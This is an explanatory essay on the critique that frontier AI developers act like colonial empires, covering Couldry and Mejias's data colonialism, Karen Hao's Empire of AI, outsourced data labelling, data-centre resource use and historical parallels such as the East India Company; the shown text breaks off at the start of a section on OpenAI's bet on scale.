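# AI developers as empires: the colonial critique, its evidence and its relation to safety concerns

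## What it means to call AI developers empires or colonisers

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Since the late 2010s, a growing number of scholars and journalists have used the vocabulary of European expansion, including "colonialism", "extraction" and "empire", to describe these companies and the technology industry around them. Pope Leo XIV adopted the word "colonialism" in May 2026. Critics charge that the companies take data, labour, land, water and energy from people who have little say, while a small group keeps the profits and makes the decisions.

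### What goes into a model

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers with random values. Training software runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the model can produce fluent text on most subjects that people have written about. The raw material is therefore human expression. Developers collect it with programs that copy web pages, and they add books, computer code, news archives and, in some cases, what their own users type. Image models learn in a similar way from captioned pictures. Developers never contacted most of the people who made this material, though some publishers have since sold licences.

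After this stage, a model reproduces abuse as readily as advice. Correcting that requires data work, in which people are paid to label, write, rank or filter material for training and testing. Developers often buy this work through outsourcing firms, and many of the workers live in the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The journalist Karen Hao described one such contract to Justin Hendrix in *Decolonizing the Future* (2025). OpenAI hired the outsourcing firm Sama to help build a content filter for its text models, and Sama gave the job to workers in Kenya. They read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse and categorised each one by whether it was violent or sexual, whether it was graphic and whether it involved a child. Some of the texts came from the internet, and OpenAI had prompted its own models to write others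 so that the filter would cover more cases. One worker, Mophat Okinyi, had a quota of 15,000 items a month. Hao puts the pay at $2 an hour.

AI models are trained on specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, using materials mined in many countries. Pope Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI, describes children and adolescents in this supply chain crushing the material that yields rare earth elements. He names no country and gives no figures there. Phones, cars and wind turbines also use rare earths, so the passage doesn't show how much of this labour is due to AI.

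The chips sit in data centres, warehouse-sized buildings that need land, a large supply of electricity and cooling, which many operators provide by evaporating water. Water withdrawal is all the water an operator takes from a source, while water consumption is the part that does not return to it. The two figures can differ widely for the same building. Demand continues after training, since every query to a finished model runs on the same kind of hardware. According to Hao, most data centres in the United States are built in rural communities, which have far less economic and political power than the companies and may not know a project is coming. In Chile she met activists who had spent years opposing a Google data centre that would have drawn on a public water source during a drought.

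Nobody in the debate seriously denies that models need these inputs. Critics call the process extraction, meaning that someone takes a resource from a place or group that receives little of the value made from it. Whether the word fits probably depends on the input. A blogger whose posts went into a training set still has the posts. A labeller in Nairobi signed a contract, perhaps because there was no better one on offer, and a town beside a data centre may never have dealt with the developer.

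### Colonialism, empire and the company-state

Colonialism means seizing and controlling other peoples' land, labour and resources for the colonisers' benefit, and justifying this with a story. An empire is a large, expanding power that rules diverse peoples on unequal terms, often through local intermediaries. Britain, for example, often left daily government to local assemblies or to indigenous rulers who paid tribute, but kept sovereignty for itself. Colonialism and imperialism overlap, and scholars do not distinguish them consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* traces the first word to the Latin *colonus*, a farmer, and the second to *imperium*, command. In this sense, colonialism suggests permanent settlement, while imperialism suggests power over a territory, whether or not settlers live there.

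Lenin changed the meaning of "imperialism" by defining it as a stage of capitalism, a system of economic exploitation. Many later writers have used the word for economic dominance without formal rule, which is usually what "American imperialism" means. The choice of definition matters for AI because no frontier developer governs a territory. The label therefore fails if an empire must govern, but it could apply in Lenin's sense, depending on how much economic control the companies have.

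Colonisers have justified conquest by claiming that it benefits the conquered, an argument often called the civilising mission. Spanish colonists said they were bringing Christianity to the Americas. Dominican missionaries there saw widespread slave labour and little religious teaching, while the indigenous population of Hispaniola fell from 250,000 to 15,000 in two decades. In the nineteenth century the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended despotic rule over peoples he considered less developed, as a way to improve them and eventually bring them to self-government. Critics of the AI industry see a similar justification in the promise that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will benefit all humanity. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

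The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano popularised the term "coloniality" for the hierarchies of race, knowledge and wealth that colonial rule put in place and that persist now that most formal colonies are gone. Hao illustrates the hierarchy of wealth in MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* with Puerto Rican sugar, whose profits paid for the Casa Lleó Morera, a mansion in Barcelona that tourists now visit for its beauty. Hao attributes Puerto Rico's continuing food insecurity to the long use of its fertile land for Spanish merchants' cash crops.

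Critics' usual model is the English East India Company, a company-state, meaning a chartered company that traded and also governed, taxed and waged war. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, recounts that its royal charter of 1600 let a body of merchants trade with Asia, make laws and punish offenders, and that later grants allowed it to raise its own forces (1661) and mint money (1677). In 1757 its troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it began taxing 10 million people, twice the population of England. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had an army of fifty thousand men. Corruption and the cost of its wars then brought on a financial crisis, which the UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* dates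 to 1772. The government bailed the Company out, and Acts of 1773 and 1784 put it under closer supervision. According to the UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, the charter of 1813 asserted the Crown's sovereignty over all the Company's territories, and in 1833 the Company lost its last monopoly, the China tea trade. It went on administering India until the Crown took over in 1858, and it ceased to exist in 1874.

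Hao describes the British East India Company as a business that gained economic leverage in India, turned it into political leverage, and became an imperial power with the full backing of the British state, which eventually nationalised it. She sees the same pattern in the US government's support for AI companies. In an interview with the magazine Big Think, she guessed that the Trump administration expects the companies' assets around the world to eventually become American assets.

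The history only partly fits that account. Hao describes a couple of hundred years of company rule over the subcontinent, but only about a century passed between the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and the end of East India Company rule in 1858. The Company also did not start out as an ordinary firm. Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) argues that it was a political body, with taxes, wars and colonies, well before it conquered Bengal. No state has given a frontier AI developer a charter to make war or levy taxes.

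The Company also had more conflict with the British state than "full backing" suggests. Srivastava examined the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and found that after the conquest of Bengal the directors stopped treating their sovereign powers as a privilege lent by Crown and Parliament and began to claim them as their own right. In Srivastava's reading, this claim drove the state to reassert its authority as much as the Company's misrule did. The precedent can therefore serve as a warning about corporate power or as an example of a government slowly regaining control of it, though the people of Bengal remained under foreign rule.

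### How the charge developed

The communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2018) gave the argument its first widely used name in *Data colonialism*. They argued that turning human life into corporate data is a new stage of colonial appropriation, and expanded this thesis in a 2019 book, *The Costs of Connection*. They were writing some years before ChatGPT, about the continuous tracking of daily life by technology companies in general.

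Hao was reading that book on her honeymoon in Spain, in cities Columbus had travelled through, while she looked into the spread of such claims among scholars. Her four-part series on AI colonialism for MIT Technology Review followed in April 2022. It covered surveillance and face data in South Africa, data labelling during Venezuela's economic collapse, ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia who organised against algorithmic control, and an Indigenous couple in New Zealand who were taking back control of their community's language data. The series did not yet focus on frontier developers. Hao also limited the comparison from the outset. She wrote that the industry does not seize land as the conquistadors did or run on mass slavery, and that saying it repeats that violence would diminish what the victims of colonialism suffered.

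*Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people. In it, Hao gives the fullest version of the AI empire thesis, the claim that frontier developers have the defining features of empires. She told Hendrix that she had originally applied the word "empire" to the AI industry as a whole, but that in the book she applies it to OpenAI and each of its rivals separately.

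A year later the charge reached a much larger audience through Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. In paragraph 178, Leo writes that colonialism today "no longer dominates only bodies, but appropriates data". His examples are health data, epidemiological profiles, genetic maps and demographic information from regions with fragile structures and little geopolitical weight, which outsiders often collect in the name of aid, research or innovation. Whoever holds such data can use it to train predictive models, steer investment, and decide ahead of others who will get medicines. Leo wants individuals to get back both the data and the power to decide who uses it, how, and for whose benefit, and he warns that the digital age will otherwise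 be "colonial in another form".

The paragraph is in a part of the letter about new forms of slavery, where Leo also writes about the millions of people, many of them young women on minimal wages, who label data and moderate content. Two paragraphs earlier, he asks pardon in the name of the Church. He acknowledges that the Holy See intervened several times in the early modern period to regulate and legitimise subjugation and, in some cases, the enslavement of "infidels".

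In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) read the Pope's choice of word as a warning about global domination by AI corporations, and discuss it alongside Hao's use of "empire". Paragraph 178 has a narrower subject, the control of population data, especially health data, and Leo names no AI company in it. His point there is much closer to the data colonialism thesis than to the description of OpenAI as an empire.

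### The points in dispute

The oldest disagreement is about whether developers *took* their training data. Everyone accepts that they copied it, but a writer whose book is copied still has the book, unlike a farmer who loses land to a coloniser. Critics therefore need to describe the loss differently, as a loss of income, of control, or of a say in what the copy is used for.

Data work is hard to judge because the answer depends on the standard of comparison. Hao contrasts pay of two dollars an hour with the million-dollar packages of OpenAI's researchers, but the same pay looks different beside other wages in Nairobi. Neither comparison accounts for the psychological harm that she reports among the workers. Whether data centres drain their host regions is more a matter of measurement. It depends on how much water and power a centre uses, how much the region has to spare, and what the region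 gets back in taxes and jobs.

The question of who decides is separate from the question of pay, because a developer could pay every worker and author well and still leave the choices about a powerful technology to a handful of executives. Mill, who spent his career in the East India Company, faced this problem in colonial government. He proposed replacing oversight by Parliament with a specialised corps of trained and salaried administrators, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he could not explain how to ensure good government by people who did not answer to the governed. AI safety researchers, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, use the term "power concentration" for a related danger, in which AI lets a very small group gain control that others cannot check or reverse.

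The historian Quinn Slobodian would accept "colonialism" only as a loose metaphor for what he regards as ordinary capitalism. Couldry and Mejias consider it the most accurate description available. Hao relies heavily on "empire" but has also called it a metaphor. The choice of word has some bearing on remedies. Governments already know how to tax, regulate or break up a company that has grown too powerful. The end of colonial rule, however, usually meant self-government for the colonised, and it is much less clear what that would involve for people whose data, work or water went into a model.

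## The view that AI firms colonise human life by taking data

Couldry and Mejias argue that companies take access to people's lives. The companies keep a continuous record of what people do, look at, write and make, and they control that record and profit from it. Couldry and Mejias set out this argument at length in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) and for general readers in *Data Grab* (2024). Slobodian, who thinks "capitalism" is a better word than "colonialism", notes in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* that their 2018 article has over 2,000 citations.

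### One photograph, from platform to model

Suppose a woman publicly posts a captioned photo of her father's allotment on a free platform. Couldry and Mejias would start their explanation before she took the photo, with an industry that regards people's lives as "just there" for it to process. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2021) discusses the work of the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who compares this attitude with *terra nullius*, the doctrine that let colonisers treat inhabited land as if nobody owned it.

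However, as Couldry and Mejias (2019) point out in *Making data colonialism liveable*, somebody has to arrange daily life so that it produces data. They call the resulting ties between people and companies "data relations", and the spaces that companies build to produce this data "data territories". The owner of such a space automatically records whatever happens there and has sole control of the record. On the platform in Leeds, the woman meant to share one picture, but the record might also include the time, the phone, the place, and which of her friends stopped to look and for how long.

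Terms of service give the taking of data a legal form. A user accepts them when she opens an account. They usually leave her the copyright in what she posts but give the platform a free, worldwide licence to store, copy and adapt it. The platform needs some such licence just to show her posts to her friends, but many companies write theirs broadly enough to cover the development of new products too.

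Next, the company turns the material into an asset by combining it with everyone else's. Couldry and Mejias stress that much of the data that affects people consists of patterns across huge datasets rather than information about them individually. Companies use these patterns to make predictions about a "data double", a statistical stand-in for the real person. A platform can use the patterns to sell advertising. It can also train a model on the data, or an outside developer's crawler may copy the public page to train one. In both cases, the picture and its caption become one training example among billions, and the finished model, which belongs to the developer, can draw an allotment on request. Usually nobody could recover the original picture from the model, although models sometimes reproduce images that occurred many times in their training data.

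Couldry and Mejias argue that a story of progress serves to justify taking data. The story includes slogans such as "AI for Social Good" and the broader belief that people can understand and govern the world properly only by collecting as much data as possible. One of their examples is Google's remark in 2019, a day after a privacy fine, that data is more like sunlight than oil. The remark is partly right, since copying data doesn't use it up. But Couldry and Mejias object that it presents data as ownerless, so questions of privacy and control never come up.

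The photograph fits this account best when the platform trains on its own users' posts. If an outside crawler copied the page, the woman never accepted that developer's terms, and the developer has to rely on copyright exceptions, whose reach courts are still deciding. Couldry and Mejias built their argument around tracking, which people mostly don't notice, whereas language and image models learn largely from things people made for others to see. By 2024 they had widened the charge to cover AI companies that treat everything humanity has produced as "fodder". The wider charge may well be justified, but losing privacy and losing control of one's published work are different harms, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

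In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a review of *Data Grab*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2025) raises a different worry about the comparison with land. She points out that data has no raw form, because whoever records it has already chosen the categories. She thinks the harm is often more like rebuilding a seafaring town without piers than stealing a community's land or oil. This hardly matters for the Leeds photograph, but it matters a great deal when a dataset sorts people by race or gender and other institutions act on the labels.

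### The Requerimiento and the click on "Accept"

In 1513 a jurist at the Spanish court drafted the Requerimiento, a declaration that conquistadors had to read to Indigenous people in the Americas before making war on them. It said that God had placed the pope over all humanity, that a pope had granted their lands to the Spanish monarchs, and that they must now accept the authority of both. If they refused or delayed, the Spaniards would attack and enslave them, and the resulting deaths would be their own fault. The Crown considered the war lawful once the text had been read, although conquistadors read it in Spanish, often without an interpreter, and some recited it to empty villages or from ships offshore.

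Couldry and Mejias compare this with terms of service. A company presents a long document in language that few users can follow, and treats a click as agreement to all of it. The publisher's description of Mejias and Couldry's *Data Grab* (2024) similarly compares contracts that colonised people signed without understanding them to clicking "Accept" without thinking. Shoshana Zuboff, the business scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", also uses the Requerimiento. According to a reader's notes on her book, she calls the technique "conquest by declaration".

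The comparison works in one respect, because both documents mainly serve the side that wrote them by making a decision already taken look procedurally proper. It is much weaker on the consequences of refusal. A person who declines a platform's terms loses the service, which can be serious if a school or an employer requires it, but people who refused the Requerimiento could have their villages burned down. Platform users also get something they want in return for accepting, while the Requerimiento offered its listeners little beyond survival under new rulers.

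Couldry and Mejias also make an argument about law that doesn't require an exact parallel with colonialism. They take it from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who approved of Europe's past conquests. Schmitt held that seizing land, though not legal in the ordinary sense, created a new order from which property law grew, and that Europe's supposedly superior rationality justified the process. In his view, a scientific map gave the mapmaker a real title to the territory. Couldry and Mejias think something similar is happening with data. Companies collect first, their possession becomes normal, and the law then regulates the details without questioning the collection itself. In their account, faith in the superior knowledge that comes from big datasets serves to justify the collection, as map-making justified conquest for Schmitt.

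They conclude that whether users consented is "beside the point". This position is more radical than the comparison with the Requerimiento suggests, because even a short, clear contract that everyone understood would not satisfy them. They also oppose paying people for their data, because they think payment would legitimise the collection. For the same reason, they would presumably see little gain in the licences that some publishers have sold to AI developers. They think Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, falls short because it relies on consent, though they credit it with challenging the idea that companies may process personal data simply because they always have.

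They want to protect the "space of the self", the basic integrity that people need in order to have a self at all, and on which they believe democracy depends. This is a strong argument against a phone logging its owner's movements all day, but a much weaker one against copying a picture that its owner chose to publish. AI training involves a lot of such copying.

Arun thinks *Data Grab* is too optimistic about law, which the book presents mostly as protection. She points out that contract law and trade secrets let companies keep exclusive control of the data they gather, and that California's Proposition 22 let Uber and Lyft classify their drivers as independent contractors. Her criticism applies more to the book than to the earlier article, which uses Schmitt to make much the same point.

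### What "more than a metaphor" means

The geographer Jim Thatcher and colleagues proposed the term "data colonialism" as a metaphor in 2016. They drew on David Harvey's idea of "accumulation by dispossession", in which capitalism grows by taking things away from people as well as by producing and selling. Couldry and Mejias kept the term but meant it literally, writing in 2019 that they were using it "to name an actual reality".

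In their December 2026 essay, Couldry and Mejias reduce colonialism to two principles: the drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an extractive elite, and the mindset that justifies the seizure. They find both in AI, where developers treat nearly everything that writers, artists and musicians have made as available for training, and where the infrastructure takes up land and natural resources. They call colonialism more than a compelling metaphor because they think the term accurately describes AI corporations' hold over human life.

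Couldry and Mejias argue that taking data serves the same function for capitalism as historical colonialism did. Mejias told IT for Change, an Indian research organisation, that they are not making a one-to-one comparison, and that historical colonialism had different contexts, methods and scale. European empires gathered land, crops and forced labour on a scale that helped make industrial capitalism possible, and Couldry and Mejias cite the historian Sven Beckert's work on cotton for the view that slavery was at the core of that system. They expect the taking of data to prepare another stage of capitalism in the same way. In 2019 they said that nobody could yet describe that stage.

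The AI boom is at least consistent with their forecast, since developers built a new industry on material that people had put online for other reasons. But the two principles are very broad. Colonialism in the usual sense also involves ruling over *other peoples*, and neither principle requires rule or foreignness. English landowners who fenced off common land and called it agricultural improvement also took an asset for an elite and had a story to excuse it, and only the requirement of global scale excludes them from the definition. A reader who accepts the two principles will easily agree that AI companies are colonial, and most of the disagreement is about whether to accept them.

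### Rival accounts of colonial power in technology

Couldry and Mejias are part of what they call a "decolonial turn" in research on data. They trace it to 2010, when Lilly Irani, Paul Dourish and colleagues proposed "postcolonial computing", a way of studying how history and unequal power shape the design of computer systems. The writers in this movement agree on much, but they differ on what they identify as colonial.

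Zuboff's work is closely related to the movement rather than part of it. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) she argues that companies claim human experience as free raw material, turn it into predictions of behaviour and sell those predictions. Couldry and Mejias largely agree with this account but differ on how far the problem extends. They read Zuboff as describing a recent and deviant form of capitalism, led by firms such as Google, that reform could correct. They themselves describe a change across the whole economy, including warehouses, workplaces, schools and insurance, with a five-century history, and they doubt that reforming a few companies would end it. Arun writes that Zuboff discusses colonialism only in terms of Britain's relationship with the United States. Her passage on the Requerimiento shows that this is not quite right, but Couldry and Mejias can still fairly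 say that she uses colonial history as a striking parallel without offering a theory of it.

Michael Kwet's concept of "digital colonialism" centres on infrastructure. Kwet (2019) argues that US companies control the software, hardware and networks on which countries in the Global South, especially in southern Africa, depend, and that this gives the companies power over political, economic and cultural life. A South African school that runs entirely on American software is dependent in Kwet's sense even if the supplier collects no data on its pupils. Couldry and Mejias object that he says little about Chinese companies in Africa or about who gets to define knowledge. Kwet has since argued that American companies have greater reach worldwide than Chinese ones.

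The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane is more concerned with the technology that companies bring in than with the data they take. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), she argues that Western companies import tools built elsewhere, present them as solutions to African social problems, and leave the continent dependent on foreign software while local products struggle to develop. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map Africa's population, which the company described as humanitarian. Birhane objects that Facebook gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about the people on the map. African control of the project might meet this objection in a way that better privacy terms would not.

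The fourth account is *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, then at DeepMind, a frontier developer, and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford. They use "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways in which algorithms reproduce colonial power structures, including the testing of risky products on populations with weak legal protection. Their examples include Cambridge Analytica's work on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. They want AI researchers to change their own practice, partly by learning from the communities their systems affect. Couldry and Mejias note that this target is narrower than theirs. A lab could follow much of the advice and still train on the same data, which is probably why people working in one could make the argument.

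Because of these differences, Zuboff, Couldry and Mejias would see the photograph from Leeds as a problem, while Kwet and Birhane, who write about the Global South, would have little reason to discuss it.

### The missing violence

The communication scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord (2019) argue that data companies' methods are not colonial, because those methods lack the brutal physical violence of colonial rule. They prefer the term "data extractivism". Arun reports that *Data Grab* divides colonial extraction into exploration, expansion, exploitation and extermination. The objection looks strongest against this scheme, because nothing a platform does with a photograph resembles literal extermination.

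Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence plays a smaller part today, but they argue that colonialism never had a single method. As colonial societies developed, they say, these societies came to use law, record-keeping and "scientific" classification in place of much of the earlier force, so the core of colonialism must be the large-scale taking of resources and the claim to be entitled to them. In *Interview with Nick Couldry*, Couldry also told Alves and Morato that companies can now get what they want without force because centuries of capitalism have accustomed people to contracts and to the thought that this is simply how things are. He argues, however, that violence has not entirely gone. When workers in Africa or Latin America accept very low pay to look at obscene and violent images all day because the world economy leaves them few choices, he regards it as violence against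 their bodies.

The point about varied methods is true, but it is not enough to support Couldry and Mejias's case, because colonial law and paperwork generally had an army behind them. The East India Company's clerks in Bengal could call on the army that had won at Plassey. The companies that gather data have had no comparable military victory. Couldry addresses this difference better in his argument about habit, where he concedes that the original force lies in the past and claims only that companies benefit from its results. That is a serious charge, but it does not show that data collection is a new conquest.

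Some critics also fear that the phrase trivialises what colonised people suffered. In a chapter of Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues' *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023), a collection by the activist and research network Tierra Común, Alejandro Mayoral Baños insists that the concept does not disregard colonial violence. He uses it to trace which colonial practices have carried over into digital technology, following Quijano in examining four areas: political authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. This gives the comparison more structure than a general resemblance would. It also shows that much of the case rests on economic inequality and control of knowledge, where the parallel with AI is easier to draw than for political authority.

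### If everyone is colonised

Couldry and Mejias say that data colonialism can happen anywhere, because human life is everywhere. The woman in Leeds is therefore among the colonised, as are most citizens of former colonial powers. This seems to ignore the particular position of the Global South. Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré (2019) warned against "data universalism", which treats data as if it worked the same way regardless of history and place. Milan and Treré did not reject the idea of data colonialism, but other scholars used their warning to criticise it. Segura and Waisbord added that events in Latin America do not follow the European and North American pattern because the region's digital infrastructure is weaker.

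Couldry and Mejias reply that although the effects of data collection cannot be assumed to be the same everywhere, companies make the same claim on data everywhere, and opponents need to recognise that claim in order to resist it. On infrastructure, they point out that US companies are building the missing connections, and that China went through the same change in less than half a century. They add that the effects of data collection are especially bad in places with a legacy of older colonialism. They also argue that a theory limited to the South is hard to apply elsewhere. Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism", for example, explains how aid agencies and companies extract data from refugees, but it is unclear what it implies about similar treatment of poor people in rich countries.

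*Data Grab* describes the old and new forms of colonialism as running side by side. Arun would go further and say that the new form builds on the old. Colonialism's inequalities still determine where people stand in the production of data. Arun doubts that ChatGPT works well in the local languages of the Kenyans who labelled text for it. Congolese children at the far end of the supply chain mine cobalt because their families have no other income.

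This answers the objection but limits what the thesis can explain. The data grab happens in both Leeds and Nairobi, so it can't explain why the Kenyan worker's position is different. That difference comes from inherited inequality, which Quijano's concept of coloniality already describes. Someone could accept that part of the argument, and most of what Kwet and Birhane say, while doubting that an Instagram user in Leeds is colonised in any useful sense.

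### From data to thinking

Couldry's next book, *Predatory AI* (2026), moves from data to the mind. It is the second volume of a trilogy called *Humanising the Future*, and its theme is that society has entered the wrong "social contract" with AI. Couldry concentrates on the damage he sees in workplaces, education and the creative sector. A German bookseller announced the book for about 26 November 2026, and the American edition is due on 19 January 2027.

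Couldry previewed the argument in a keynote in Bremen, which the media scholar Axel Bruns wrote up in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In Couldry's view, social media turned social life into data, and generative AI now captures thinking. People use it to frame questions, find ideas and draft text, and companies can use those exchanges to train the next model. Employers make AI a required skill, and staff spend time correcting its mistakes. Couldry fears that people will lose abilities they no longer practise, and that institutions such as universities will change their idea of expertise with hardly any debate. He also says that ordinary users take part willingly, so this is not a revolution from above.

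That last admission changes the argument, because *The Costs of Connection* was about companies taking something from people. A student who lets a model write her essays also loses something, but nobody takes it from her, and the older word for her situation is dependence. Colonial history still offers parallels, since colonial schools taught many people to distrust their own knowledge. Researchers can also measure deskilling more easily than the colonisation of life in general. Couldry grants that language models are useful in some settings, and he thinks talk of AGI distracts from these everyday effects. But more capable models would probably strengthen his case, because people have more reason to hand their thinking to a system that does it well.

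## The view that frontier labs are empires, with OpenAI as the leading case

Couldry and Mejias describe the taking of data as a process that goes on throughout the economy and that nobody in particular began. Hao's *Empire of AI* attributes the AI industry's present demand for data, labour, land and electricity to a series of choices that executives and researchers at OpenAI made in the years before ChatGPT. In her account, competitors who might have chosen differently copied OpenAI.

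### How Hao reported the book

Hao studied mechanical engineering and worked briefly at a start-up before becoming a journalist. In 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory little known outside the field, let her spend three days there for MIT Technology Review. She recalls in Cadwalladr's *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (2026) that she asked two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem, and that Brockman paused for about twelve seconds. Her 2020 profile described a gap between OpenAI's talk of openness and its behaviour. She later learned that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff by email that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, but that a public fight would only draw attention to it. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years, as Deck (2025) notes in *The True Threat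 of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation.

Hao had meant to write about the AI industry and colonialism in general, but her book came to center on OpenAI. According to C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, she began thinking about a book in mid-2022 and decided to write it after ChatGPT arrived late that year. Hendrix counts 90 current and former OpenAI staff among the roughly 260 people she interviewed, along with 40 people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI, a large supplier of data work. She also drew on company memos and Slack messages.

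OpenAI at first agreed to cooperate with Hao's book. She says in Mashable's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025) that the talks lasted almost six months before the company changed its mind. She suspects it withdrew because she had annoyed it by writing to employees directly, and because it had other books to choose from. Shortly before publication, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He wrote that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but he did not name Hao or identify an error. In late 2025 she told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book.

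The company's silence leaves readers without its version of many events, which matters most where Hao attributes motives. The best-known correction came from an outsider, Andy Masley, who noticed that a comparison of water use in Chile was a thousand times too high.

The book alternates chapters on OpenAI's offices with reporting from Kenya, Colombia, Chile and Uruguay, and chapter titles such as "A Civilizing Mission" and "Plundered Earth" reinforce the colonial comparison. Deck finds the argument about empire compelling but says it often recedes when Hao returns to intrigue in San Francisco.

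### What makes a company an empire

In the prologue, which a bookseller published as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Hao writes that empire is the only metaphor she has found for what these companies are. As in her earlier series, she grants that they do not use the violence of the colonial powers. In January 2026 she told The Intercept that the book focuses on four parallels: empires take resources that are not their own, exploit labour, control information, and claim to be on a moral mission that a worse empire threatens.

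The resources include the work of artists and writers, photographs that people left on sites such as Flickr, and the land, energy and water that data centres need. In Uruguay, Hao met Daniel Pena, a scholar who sued the environment ministry to make it reveal how much water a proposed Google data centre would use. He won in 2023, when thousands of people also protested against the government's indulgence of water-intensive industries. The case is good evidence of secrecy, since Pena had to sue to get the figures. It less clearly shows seizure, because Uruguay's own government withheld them, though Hao could reply that empires often worked through local rulers.

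Hao's critique of labour concerns rank as much as pay. She told Hendrix that empire rests on a belief that some people are superior and may rule the rest. She sees only ideology behind the pay gap between OpenAI's researchers and the Kenyan filter workers. Far fewer people can design a large model than can label a paragraph, which explains why a gap exists but not its size or the workers' poor protection against psychological harm. Hao also counts automation as part of the pattern, because the companies sell products that compete with the artists whose pictures they used.

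In *Too early to tell*, a long and mostly admiring review, Tibor Dessewffy thinks that Hao's sympathy for these workers sometimes leads her to claim more than her analysis supports. Venezuelans took up data work because of an economic collapse that the AI industry did not cause. He sees the industry as exploiting existing inequality and sometimes making it worse. Hao could accept that, but she would then need to separate the harm that AI companies add from the harm that already existed.

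Hao's argument about knowledge starts from how open AI companies were when she began covering them in 2018, when they commonly published their data, methods and even finished models. OpenAI later stopped describing how it built its models, citing safety. Hao told Mashable that outsiders often cannot find out how much energy the systems use or where the data centres are. Most AI researchers now work for the companies or take their money, and she says the industry censors research with inconvenient results. Early in the book, she covers the dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the costs and risks of large language models. Its co-author Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove her name. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

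"Censorship" is probably too strong a word for most of what Hao describes. Dessewffy takes her to mean unequal access and visibility rather than formal censorship, and that claim is easier to defend. A university researcher can publish whatever she likes about a model but may have no way to examine how its developer trained it.

Hao extends the point about knowledge to language, arguing in a passage in the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* that large language models speed up the loss of smaller languages. Only a few languages have enough text online to train such models well. As the models become part of ordinary digital life, speakers of other languages have more reason to use English for work and study. The mechanism is plausible, but people were giving up small languages for economic reasons long before ChatGPT, and the passage includes no estimate of how much the models add to the loss.

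The evidence for the civilising mission comes mostly from OpenAI itself. De Haro's *How AI Companies Became Empires* reports Hao's view that the promise to benefit all humanity solved a hiring problem, because the founders could not outbid Google for researchers and offered them a cause. Hao opens her book with a saying that Altman quoted in a 2013 blog post, that the most successful people build religions. In Masters of Scale's *How today’s AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, she recalls that he also thought a company was the best way to build a religion.

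Hao first assumed that the talk of utopia and extinction was salesmanship. She changed her mind after interviewing employees whose voices shook when they spoke about AI destroying humanity. At two company retreats, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy that represented a deceitful AGI. Sincerity does not weaken the comparison, since many missionaries also believed what they preached. It matters more whether people use the mission to excuse burdens that other people bear. Hao gives one direct example. She says that when she asked OpenAI about the Kenyan filtering work while reporting for The Wall Street Journal, the company answered that such work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. That answer is partly valid, because a filter that stops a chatbot from producing child abuse material does protect people, but it does not explain the rate of pay.

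Finally, empires justify themselves by claiming to be better than their rivals. Hao told Hendrix that the British claimed to be better than the Dutch, and the French claimed to be better than the British. OpenAI's founders cast Google as the company that could not be trusted with AGI, and much of Silicon Valley now says the same about China. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Hao adds that fear of AI going rogue has a similar use, because it lets a company argue that the technology is safe only in its own hands. She is right that the argument is convenient for whoever makes it, but that doesn't make it false. Whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous depends on China as well as on the motives of American executives.

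### How a bet on scale became a race

Hao also offers an explanation of how the five features came about. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was already pursuing AGI when OpenAI started in 2015. She says that OpenAI, unlike DeepMind, treated AGI as a race and assumed that it required enormous resources.

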